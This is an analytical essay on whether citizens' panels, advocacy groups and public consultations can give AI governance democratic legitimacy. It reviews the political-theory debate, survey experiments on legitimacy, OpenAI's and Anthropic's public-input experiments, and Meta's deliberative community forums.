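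The objection still holds for people who know how they differ from the panel. A devout Catholic learns little about her own considered view from a mostly secular panel's verdict on how chatbots should discuss abortion. The objection also applies to panels whose volunteers were atypical and to close votes, since an outsider can infer almost nothing from a result of 52 to 48.

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, replies instead that people constantly follow doctors, ships' captains, newspapers and trade unions, using their own judgment about whom to trust. He imagines a citizen who follows majorities because, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way more often than any other rule would. Lafont accepts that this citizen is not deferring blindly, but she doesn't accept that the same is true of someone who follows majorities because they are likely to be correct. A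 correct decision may still conflict with that person's values, and knowing only that it is correct doesn't tell her what else she must now believe.

Her example is the editing of human embryos, which someone might permit because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the harm. The two reasons have different implications for the next case. A panel on AI could approve the release of a model because members thought misuse was very unlikely, or because they thought the medical benefits justified a real risk of misuse. If the panel publishes only its vote, outsiders can't tell which reason it had, and the company will choose the interpretation that suits it when it releases the next model.

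Lafont thinks panels can help a democracy by challenging majority opinion, monitoring officials or drawing attention to problems early, as long as they leave the decisions to others. Fishkin concedes part of her case. He describes a "trilemma" in which achieving any two of political equality, good deliberation and mass participation tends to crowd out the third, and a random sample gives up mass participation. His ideal is a national holiday on which everyone can deliberate in local meetings, with the sample as second best.

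*How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become Before …* replies to Lafont that a country could introduce lotteries gradually and stop at a mixture of elected and randomly chosen bodies, which would largely answer her fears about deference and alienation. A panel that oversaw AI companies would leave elections unchanged. It would mostly take over decisions from company executives, whom the public did not choose either. People already defer to OpenAI about what its models will say, though they have less reason to expect to agree with OpenAI than with a fair sample of the public. Lafont could answer that a law passed by elected representatives would be better, and she is probably right where a legislature is willing to write one.

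### Authority and answerability

A panel gets whatever authority it has from the body that convenes it. Inviting some people to volunteer does not obtain the consent of the other 200 million adults. If a parliament sets up the panel by statute, voters have authorised it indirectly, much as they have authorised juries. If Anthropic or Meta convenes it, the authority is the company's, and the company can withdraw it.

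Panels' greatest weakness is accountability to the public. *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024), a post hostile to Lafont's view on a blog that favours sortition, quotes her complaint that citizens have "no formal tools of holding them accountable". Panel members can't be voted out, and they have left the panel by the time their advice proves bad. The usual defence, as Lafont describes it, is that representatives can be kept honest either by the threat of dismissal or by choosing people who already want what the public wants and so need less watching. Politicians need the threat because they have careers to protect, the argument runs, but panel members have no donors or party and can follow their own view of the public interest.

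That is a fair reason to expect honesty, and it fits with the panel's resistance to capture. But it doesn't help a citizen who thinks an honest panel got it wrong. She can at most demand that the panel publish its reasons and evidence, and that some elected body be able to overrule it.

Advocacy groups answer to their members or donors, not to the public. If a group had a million paying members in the imaginary country of 200 million adults, it would have authority from half of one per cent of them. But for those members, a group passes Lafont's test more easily than a panel does. Someone who joins a child-safety campaign knows roughly what it will ask of an AI company next year because it has asked for similar things before, whereas nobody can know what the next panel will ask for until it has met.

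### The case for organised publics

Some political scientists think that the search for a good sample rests on a mistaken idea of what a public is. Their view goes back to the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that a public consists of the people affected by a problem, once they recognise it and organise to deal with it. People mostly form their political opinions in churches, unions, parties and campaigns, rather than alone before a discussion, and there they also learn to bargain with people who want something else. Losers accept defeat because they expect to return and may win next time. On this view, a panel that meets for a few weekends can give useful advice but cannot strike a lasting bargain, because its members cannot promise that anyone outside will keep to it.

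ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, shows what a lasting organisation can do that a sample can't. It brings together churches, 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, about 500 child-care centres, a network of Black barbershops and groups of rural white workers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, the barbershops and some rural members supported the ruling. The coalition could easily have split, but its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday to work through disagreements, and the groups decided to stay together. In 2023 they helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

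A second case, closer to AI, is the algorithm that helps decide which patients in the United States receive donated kidneys. The weight it gives to age or medical history can determine who lives. Doctors and scientists at first dominated the argument over a new version. Patients and donors' families, who had different ideas about what was fair, then won a place in it. Reaching a rule that most of them could accept took ten years. A panel would have finished in months, but its members would not have had to live with the result, and the patients might have seen no reason to accept it.

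Both examples support the claim that organised people can settle conflicts between their interests, and that taking part makes a settlement easier to accept. They are less helpful to the groups now campaigning about AI. ISAIAH's members pray, work or raise children in its constituent organisations, whereas a supporter of an AI campaign may only have joined a mailing list. The political scientists who make this argument admit that groups like ISAIAH are unusual today. They also point out that having many clubs and societies doesn't guarantee democracy, since those in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to rise. And the kidney debate succeeded partly because patients and doctors had to deal with one another in the same forum, whereas an advocacy group outside a company has no such forum.

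### Intensity and affected interests

A majority vote counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. Suppose a new chatbot feature is worth $10 a year to each of 90 people and does $500 worth of harm to each of 10 others. A vote among the hundred would approve it 90 to 10, although the losses come to $5,000 and the gains to $900. An organised group can show how large the losses are. Parents whose children have come to harm after talking to a chatbot have stronger reasons than a random citizen to follow the subject, and they will keep following it.

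A panel can take account of how much a decision matters to different people if its members listen to those who would lose, and then vote against their own small advantage. But the organiser has to invite those people. If the harm falls on one person in a thousand, a panel of 150 will most likely include none of them, so somebody will have to find them and bring them in as witnesses, which advocacy groups already do.

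It is hard to tell from outside how strongly people feel, though, because a loud campaign may reflect strong feeling or a large budget. People who each lose a little seldom organise, even if their combined losses are greater than anyone else's. Some of the gravest dangers from AI, such as a model helping someone to start a pandemic, would also put almost everybody at risk. If those affected should have a voice, that is a reason to consult a sample of the whole population rather than any one campaign.

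The main objection to advocacy groups is that donors decide which harms have a group working on them. The staff then choose the campaigns, and they have reason to prefer ones that attract attention and money. A worry that is widespread among poorer people but doesn't interest donors may have no group at all. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition between groups to keep them honest, but competition doesn't help much here, because a rival group also needs a donor.

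Lacking a public mandate does not make an advocacy group's evidence less reliable. A campaigner can show that a company released a model without running a test it had promised, whether or not anyone elected her. A mandate becomes important when the group makes decisions on the public's behalf, such as settling a lawsuit or agreeing that a certain level of danger is acceptable.

### Whether outsiders accept the result

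Lafont argues that surveys cannot settle who has the right to decide, because people can be wrong about that. But a panel that no outsiders trust would be of little use, and researchers have tested how outsiders react to panels.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, recruited 1,309 Irish adults online and asked whether Ireland should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week. They described an imaginary decision that always went against the respondent. In a third of cases there was no citizens' panel. In another third, a panel recommended what the respondent wanted but was overruled. In the rest, the panel recommended the opposite and the decision-makers followed its advice. The final decision came from parliament for half of the respondents and from a referendum for the other half. Everyone rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the outcome from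 0 to 10.

| Feature of the process | Change in fairness rating | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Panel, advice overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

When decision-makers followed a panel's advice, people on the losing side thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result. When decision-makers overruled the panel, those people still thought the process somewhat fairer than with no panel, but they were no more willing to accept the result. It made no clear difference whether politicians or voters overruled the panel. The gains were mainly among people with little trust in politicians, whom a company's own assurances are also least likely to persuade. A referendum had a larger effect than a panel in every comparison, which fits Lafont's view that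 people value having a say themselves.

The study found no backlash when a panel's advice was overruled, but later work suggests that the gain can turn into a loss. A company that convenes a panel for the sake of its reputation therefore takes a risk if it ignores the panel's advice.

How closely a panel resembles the population strongly affects these ratings. In late 2022, researchers gave 1,308 Irish residents a similar story but varied the panel's make-up. A panel that closely matched the population raised both ratings by about 60% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If the panel had five percentage points too many graduates, the gain in fairness fell by about half. If it had twenty points too many people who disagreed with the respondent, the gain disappeared. Real panels have biases of this size, so an organiser who publishes honest figures on a panel's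 make-up may lose much of the credit that the lottery was meant to bring.

James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien investigated where this trust comes from by surveying 1,018 people in Northern Ireland. They told respondents about a real one-day panel of 49 citizens that had discussed whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. Respondents scored the panel's members 6.1 out of 10 for being "like me", and local politicians 2.5. Each extra point of likeness was associated with about 0.65 points more support for citizens' assemblies in general, and about 0.57 points more willingness to accept this panel's conclusions. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the idea of a panel may have been more inclined to see its members as like themselves.

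Lafont thinks respondents meant two different things by "like me". They liked that the members were ordinary citizens, but they also wanted enough members who shared their position on the union, and others who disagreed with them. To her, this shows that they wanted someone to represent their side and did not see just any ordinary person as a substitute for themselves.

Direct comparisons between panels and advocacy groups are rare. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,376 people that covered 42 policy issues and six sources of advice: citizens' assemblies, experts, public meetings, written consultations, polls and interest groups. People saw a decision as more legitimate when an assembly had advised on it than when there was no outside advice, but assemblies ranked in the middle, behind experts and written consultations. On average, advice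 from interest groups did not make a decision seem less legitimate; only polls did. Stressing that an assembly was representative, or that its members had deliberated, made no noticeable difference.

Graham also found that advice improved the losers' view of the process most, but did not make them more willing to accept the outcome. This finding is less encouraging than the Irish result, and it is based on many more issues. In *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, the political scientist Welp (2026) argues that panels are not a way to restore trust at all. The experiments do not support so strong a conclusion, but they measure reactions to a short description of a government's decision. People may be more suspicious of a panel that a technology company has paid for.

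Panels can give decisions about AI the "broader legitimacy" that supporters of outside oversight often claim for it, but only in a limited sense. A well-recruited panel brings a wider range of people into the decision than a company, an evaluator or an advocacy group does, and its considered view is better evidence of what the public would accept. However, its mandate is no broader than that of the body that set it up, and people outside the panel have less control over it than over politicians. An advocacy group has a better claim to speak for people already suffering a harm, provided that they can direct the group, but it should not present their demands as the public's. Only an elected legislature could provide the mandate that both lack. In Graham's experiment, the setting in which decision-makers used the advice mattered more than who had given it.

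## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic asked the public for rules?

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public decide how AI models should behave. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, discusses them and reaches a decision by a transparent method. A citizens' panel fits that definition fairly well, but the announcement mentions sortition only in a footnote, as one of several ways to reach a decision, and OpenAI favoured methods that could run online with large numbers of people over meetings in person.

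OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour, because it could test an answer by changing a model and comparing the two versions. Applicants could choose from a list of questions, such as how far a chatbot should adapt to a user's tastes, when it should give medical or legal advice, and whether its answers about women's rights should depend on the country it is used in. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October, about three months after the planned date for choosing the winners. The results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now", and the company said that better methods of getting answers mattered more than the answers themselves.

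According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a committee of its staff and outside experts on democratic governance picked ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams' projects ranged from video discussions to public audits of AI models. Three of the projects, Collective Dialogues, Generative Social Choice and Democratic Fine-Tuning, best show how differently a company can treat disagreement among the people it consults.

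### Collective Dialogues

The Collective Dialogues team looked for rules that nearly everyone could accept, and wrote a short policy in about two weeks (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*). The team recruited 250 to 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the group to match the census. On a text platform called Remesh, participants read some background, answered open questions, such as how a chatbot should handle vaccine questions on which doctors disagree, and then voted on a selection of other people's answers. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so software used these votes to estimate how each person would have voted on the rest.

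The team then ranked each answer by its lowest support in any demographic group. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans agree with one answer, and 70% of each party agree with another, both answers have 70% support overall, but the second ranks higher because its lowest support is 70% rather than 50%. GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into draft clauses, the organisers chose which to keep, and experts revised them. A second group of 250 to 300 people commented on the draft, and a third group of 1,000 voted on the final version.

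The team ran the process three times, at a cost of roughly $10,000 each.

| Policy | Participants | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | 78% | 72% |

Each of the three policies, taken as a whole, had at least 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%.

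This is a good result for a subject as divisive as vaccines, although participants voted on a single policy with no alternative. Many of the clauses were also hard to object to, such as one requiring the model to trust medical journals over drug companies when the two conflict. Support for a policy rose after participants had gone through it clause by clause. Konya and colleagues take this as a sign of deliberation, but participants may also have found it awkward to reject a document after agreeing with most of its parts.

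Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the method is little help when people remain divided and the company still has to choose. In every session, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to stop a chatbot answering certain questions, and majority voting produced rules they strongly disliked.

### Generative Social Choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to preserve such differences. The method produces a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

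Participants begin by writing down their opinions in their own words. A language model then predicts how well a statement would express each person's view, and writes new statements to suit particular groups. The procedure looks for the statement that would best suit some group of 20, measured by how well it suits the least satisfied member. It assigns the statement to those 20, sets them aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until it has five statements.

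The mathematics guarantees a kind of proportional representation. Let *n* be the number of participants, *k* the number of statements on the list, and *u*ᵢ(α) a score for how well statement α expresses person *i*'s view. The list is fair if the participants can be divided equally among its statements without leaving out any group of at least *n*/*k* people. A group is left out if, for some statement α and some score θ, *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in the group, but each member's assigned statement scores below θ for that member.

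Suppose 20 of the 100 participants think a chatbot should never remember anything about its users, and each would score a statement saying so at least 8 out of 10. The list must then give at least one of the 20 a statement they would score 8 or higher. The other 19 could still all get statements they would score below 8, and the guarantee does not cover groups of fewer than 20.

The guarantee also assumes that the language model's predictions are perfect, so the team tested the method on real people. The team condensed the opinions of 100 Americans on abortion policy into five statements, then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of them. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), reports that the earlier work also produced five statements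 on how far chatbots should personalise their answers, a question on OpenAI's list.

A company can learn from such a list which opinions people hold and roughly how common each is. But if it needs a single default for all users, it still has to decide which opinion to follow.

### Democratic Fine-Tuning

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team asked people about the values behind their opinions. A chatbot showed each participant a scenario and wrote a "values card", a short description of what that person thought a good response should pay attention to. Participants could then review and evaluate the cards.

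*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a later version of the method, in which people compare two cards for the same situation and judge which is wiser. Each comparison links one card to the wiser one, and the links form a "moral graph".

In an invented example, a student tells a chatbot that she wants to leave university. One card recommends giving her honest information about the costs, and another recommends helping her work out why she is unhappy. If most participants judge the second card wiser, the link points to it, and a chatbot trained on the graph would begin by asking her what is wrong. The link might point the other way for a student who has already decided and needs to know about her loan, a distinction that a short list of general principles can't easily make.

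The method's main attraction is that people who disagree about whether the student should leave may still agree on how to advise her. But they may simply call their own values wiser. Because a chatbot helps write the cards, its phrasing can also influence what people think they believe.

### What the grant teams learned

Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that companies may need to consult the public often, or use methods thorough enough to identify more lasting values. The second option is better. According to Fishkin, answers are unstable because most people have had little reason to think about the question, and repeating a quick survey does not give them a reason to.

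Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to approve more of how AI models behave. This may partly explain the high approval for the Collective Dialogues policies, since Prolific recruits online and matching a sample to the census does not correct for optimism about AI.

Most teams struggled to recruit people with poor internet access, and the tools worked less well for some of the people they did reach. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held focus groups online and in person but had trouble transcribing them because speech-recognition software handled Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon badly. Another team, Inclusive.AI, gave participants tokens to spread across statements so they could show how strongly they felt. People considered voting methods fairer and more democratic when the methods captured strength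 of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. When VentureBeat interviewed the team that month, it had two members and was looking for two more. One of them, Tyna Eloundou, called citizens' assemblies the closest modern parallel to the team's work and admitted that many would consider the goal a "moonshot". A year later, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader public input in future.

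### OpenAI's 2025 study of the Model Spec

The team published its first complete attempt, OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued.

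OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret as an endorsement of OpenAI's rules. Four answers make six pairs. If agreement means putting a pair in the same order, 80% is about five of the six pairs, and a random ranking would match three on average. A more serious problem is that OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which the company says probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and different ones could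 have produced a different figure.

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and tested whether ranking by that wording matched the participants better. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, then used a model to check whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. However, a researcher could not read all the responses this way if there were many more participants.

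Both approaches infer a general rule from reactions to particular answers. This is risky because someone may prefer a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory because it is short, without wanting chatbots to be blunter in general. Showing participants the proposed rule and asking whether they agreed with it would be an obvious check. OpenAI did not do this, and lists the omission among the study's limitations.

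The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, which adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. A summary by an AI vendor, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), describes three outcomes:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, candidate or party. The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October includes this wording.
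- Many participants wanted models to tailor political content to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the danger of manipulating individuals on a large scale.
- A large share wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it was exploring this, but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

The adopted change clarified a rule that already allowed general political persuasion, while the other two requests would have made the models more permissive. The Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules. The ban on targeted political manipulation has the highest rank, and neither users nor developers can override it. Participants therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot change themselves.

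OpenAI may still have been right to refuse. A participant who compares four answers to one user has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends millions of tailored messages. OpenAI itself notes that participants judged answers in isolation and did not weigh one principle against another. But that is a reason to tell the participants about the danger and ask them again. On a citizens' panel, an expert witness could have explained the danger in an afternoon, and the members could have decided whether it outweighed the benefits.

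In January 2026 the team published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), on the reasons behind the rankings. It used about 15,000 criteria that the original participants had written or rated, covering 986 prompts. On the basic-income question, for example, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The researchers also made a shorter set that kept up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt.

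Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. When the criteria scored two answers differently, the typical participant preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the same order. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and they present the data as a tool for examining disagreement. Anyone outside OpenAI can use the data to compare a model's answers with what these people wanted, which makes it more useful for scrutiny than the 80% figure.

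### Anthropic's collective constitution

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had written. It ran the experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. The experiment built on Anthropic's usual training method, Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, a model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and the developer uses these choices to train the final model. Anthropic could therefore replace its own principles with the public's and leave everything else unchanged.

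Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company for *Collective Constitutional AI*. They matched the sample to the population on age, gender, income and region, but not race, because the company did not offer it. They also screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because people without that background had given poor data in a pilot. This screening probably made the statements more useful, but it excluded people who might be affected by AI without following the news about it.

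Participants used a version of the opinion-mapping tool Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. The group submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That reason was sensible at the time, but the removal shows how organisers can exclude a political question by making a technical judgment.

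To choose among the rest, they sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two figures:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A makes up 65% of participants, and 98% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement. The statement has about 85% support overall but scores only 0.59, so it would miss the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95.

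*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis otherwise favourable to the experiment, objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than a simple majority, since either group can block a statement that the other likes. But a minority can't use it to get a principle adopted over the other group's objections. The minority's protection also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. If a minority of 5% is spread across both groups, its unanimous opposition would hardly lower a statement's score.

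The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Most statements had clear majorities for or against them, so participants seemed to agree more than one might expect.

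Participants may have agreed partly because the statements were so general. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and kind, but it may have to choose between the two when a user shows it a bad first novel. Huang and colleagues left the model to deal with such conflicts rather than asking participants how to settle them, which they acknowledge would need much more human input. Discussion would have been most valuable here, but Polis does not provide for it.

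Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. They scored almost identically on a general test of knowledge and language (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful, and the model with Anthropic's constitution had a barely significant advantage on harmlessness.

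The clearest difference was in bias. One test poses questions without enough information to answer them and records whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. One automated test and one model per constitution are limited support for that conclusion, but the experiment does show that adopting the public's rules did little to reduce performance.

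On a test that compares a model's opinions with those of Americans across the political spectrum, the public's model surprisingly resembled every group slightly less, by two or three percentage points. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and the researchers think the resemblance fell because the model more often declined to give an opinion.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were from the same generation as Claude Instant 1.2, a small 2023 system, and a modern model might respond quite differently to the same list. The researchers also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution.

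### What the companies have done since

The experiment had one small effect on Anthropic's products. According to Claude 3's March 2024 model card, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution as a result of this research. But Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote the new version of the constitution, published in January 2026, with contributions from Claude and a handful of outside experts and without input from Claude's tens of millions of users.

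Anthropic has shown that it can reach those people. Over a week in 2025, it had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. Such conversations can reveal concerns that survey writers didn't think of. But the interviewees all used Claude, and each spoke to a machine rather than to other people. Landemore does not suggest that they had any say over the constitution.

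At OpenAI, staff also make the final decisions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with internal problems, new products and revised safety policies. The company says that this feedback, which includes criticism and online forms as well as organised consultations, has led to many changes since 2024.

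Landemore, who advised OpenAI's grant programme, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". She wants the company to finish the work on a far larger scale. The record supports her criticism. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, but its main published study of the Model Spec involved only about 1,000 people.

However, the number of participants is not the main problem. A well-chosen sample of 1,000 can represent a large population reasonably well, and asking a million people to rank answers alone would not have told them about the dangers of political targeting. OpenAI could have learned more from 150 people who had time to hear the arguments, if it had also committed to acting on their conclusions or explaining publicly why it would not.

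### Which oversight tasks the public took part in

All of these exercises concerned the values and rules for how models behave. None of them asked participants how much danger from a new model would be acceptable, or gave them a role in checking whether a company had followed its safety framework or in penalising it for a breach. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but the grants did not cover those decisions.

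The public only advised, even on the rules for models. Anthropic came closest to transferring power when it trained a model on the public's constitution as an experiment, but the researchers chose the formula and cut-off that determined which statements went into it. Anthropic still chose the rules for the models it sold.

None of the main studies chose participants through the kind of lottery used for citizens' panels. Konya et al. and Huang et al. balanced their samples on a few traits, but drew them from people who had already signed up for paid online research. The 2025 study of the Model Spec required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

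Some of the grant projects included real discussion, as in Rappler's focus groups and the video meetings that OpenAI mentions. The studies that produced rules or proposed changes included much less. Participants in Collective Dialogues read and rated one another's answers but never spoke directly, and those who wrote Anthropic's collective constitution could only vote on other people's statements. In OpenAI's 2025 study, participants did not see the criteria others had written. Meta's community forums, which brought people together in small online groups, came closer to deliberation.

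## What did Meta's community forums show about deliberation on AI?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did more than OpenAI or Anthropic to get members of the public to talk to one another. Since 2022 it has sponsored community forums about its technology, most of them online deliberative polls. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has helped run every forum since the first pilot. According to Democracy Technologies, a news site about public participation, no private company had previously commissioned a deliberative poll about its own products.

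Meta lists six forums in an overview that it updated in June 2026.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (pilot) | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
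| November 2025 | AI agents (industry-wide) | India, United States | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | India, United States | 550 |

### How the online poll works

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the method of the October 2023 forum on how AI chatbots should treat their users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,300 adults in the four countries, and about 5,500 of them were interested in an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to the forum. They put the other 1,502 in a control group, which answered surveys before and after the event but received no briefing and did not join the discussions. The forum had 1,545 participants, and 1,108 members of the control group completed the second survey.

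Chang and colleagues overstate how far the results generalise to each country's population. YouGov recruits from people who have signed up for its panels, and fewer than one in ten of those it surveyed took part in the forum. The researchers weighted the results for age, sex and education, but not for interest in technology. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Where users and non-users disagreed, the non-users were generally more cautious, so having too few of them would make the public look more permissive than it is.

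The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that worked on the forum for Meta, wrote the educational materials, and an advisory committee vetted them. Participants received a 50-page pack that explained how chatbots work and gave arguments for and against each proposal. In 2025 they could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing, and 57% of the American participants did so.

The 2023 forum met online over a weekend for two sessions of about three hours each. Software divided participants into video calls of roughly eight to twelve people, with no human moderator. Recorded videos introduced each stage. Anyone who wanted to speak joined a queue and got up to 45 seconds, while the software prompted quiet members to contribute and flagged offensive language. Each group then suggested questions for a panel of six experts, who answered the most popular ones in a session for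 all participants.

A reporter from Democracy Technologies watched some of the groups. Many participants did not realise they could end their turn early, so the group often sat in silence until the 45-second turn ran out. Some people left their cameras off and never spoke, despite repeated prompts. But participants also had real discussions. When one group considered romantic relationships with chatbots, a participant who had no objection cited the film *Her*. Another found the idea creepy, then wondered whether it might do less harm than prostitution.

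Participants in all four countries rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10. In the 2025 forum on wearables, over 90% of American participants agreed that the software gave everyone a chance to take part, though 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

### One proposal in detail

In 2023, participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One of these would let chatbots use a person's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed". Among American participants, support fell from 44% to 34% during the forum, and opposition rose from 36% to 52%. Some of the new opponents had probably been undecided, since the share answering "don't know" fell from 10% to 4%.

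The average American rating fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15 (the figures are rounded). But the control group's rating also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. Its members had not read the briefing or discussed anything, so something else must have changed their minds. They may have seen a news story, or thought more about privacy because the first survey had asked about it. To estimate the forum's own effect, the researchers subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change:

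−0.97 − (−0.37) = −0.60

This figure is called a difference in differences. It suggests that more than a third of the fall would have happened without the forum.

| Country | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not statistically significant) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

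The control group matters most for the German result. Without it, the forum would seem to have caused a fall of almost a full point, but half of that fall also occurred among people who had not attended. The effect was larger in Brazil, but the comparison is less reliable because the two groups started 0.67 points apart.

The calculation assumes that, without the forum, participants would have changed their minds as much as the control group did. That is uncertain because only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey, which took far less time. People willing to spend a weekend discussing AI may have been following the news about it more closely.

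The comparison also cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing. Someone who had only read the arguments about privacy might have changed her mind just as much as someone who had also met online for six hours. A second control group that received the briefing but did not meet would have helped to settle this. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a forum or just send people a leaflet.

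### How many opinions changed

The published comparison covers 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 results. Thirty of these were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The forum changed some opinions, but it had no clear effect in nearly four fifths of cases. In the United States, it had a clear effect on only four of the 36 proposals. Chang and colleagues argue that it is also useful to know which opinions survive counter-arguments. That is fair, but a cheaper ordinary poll would have produced much the same answer in those cases.

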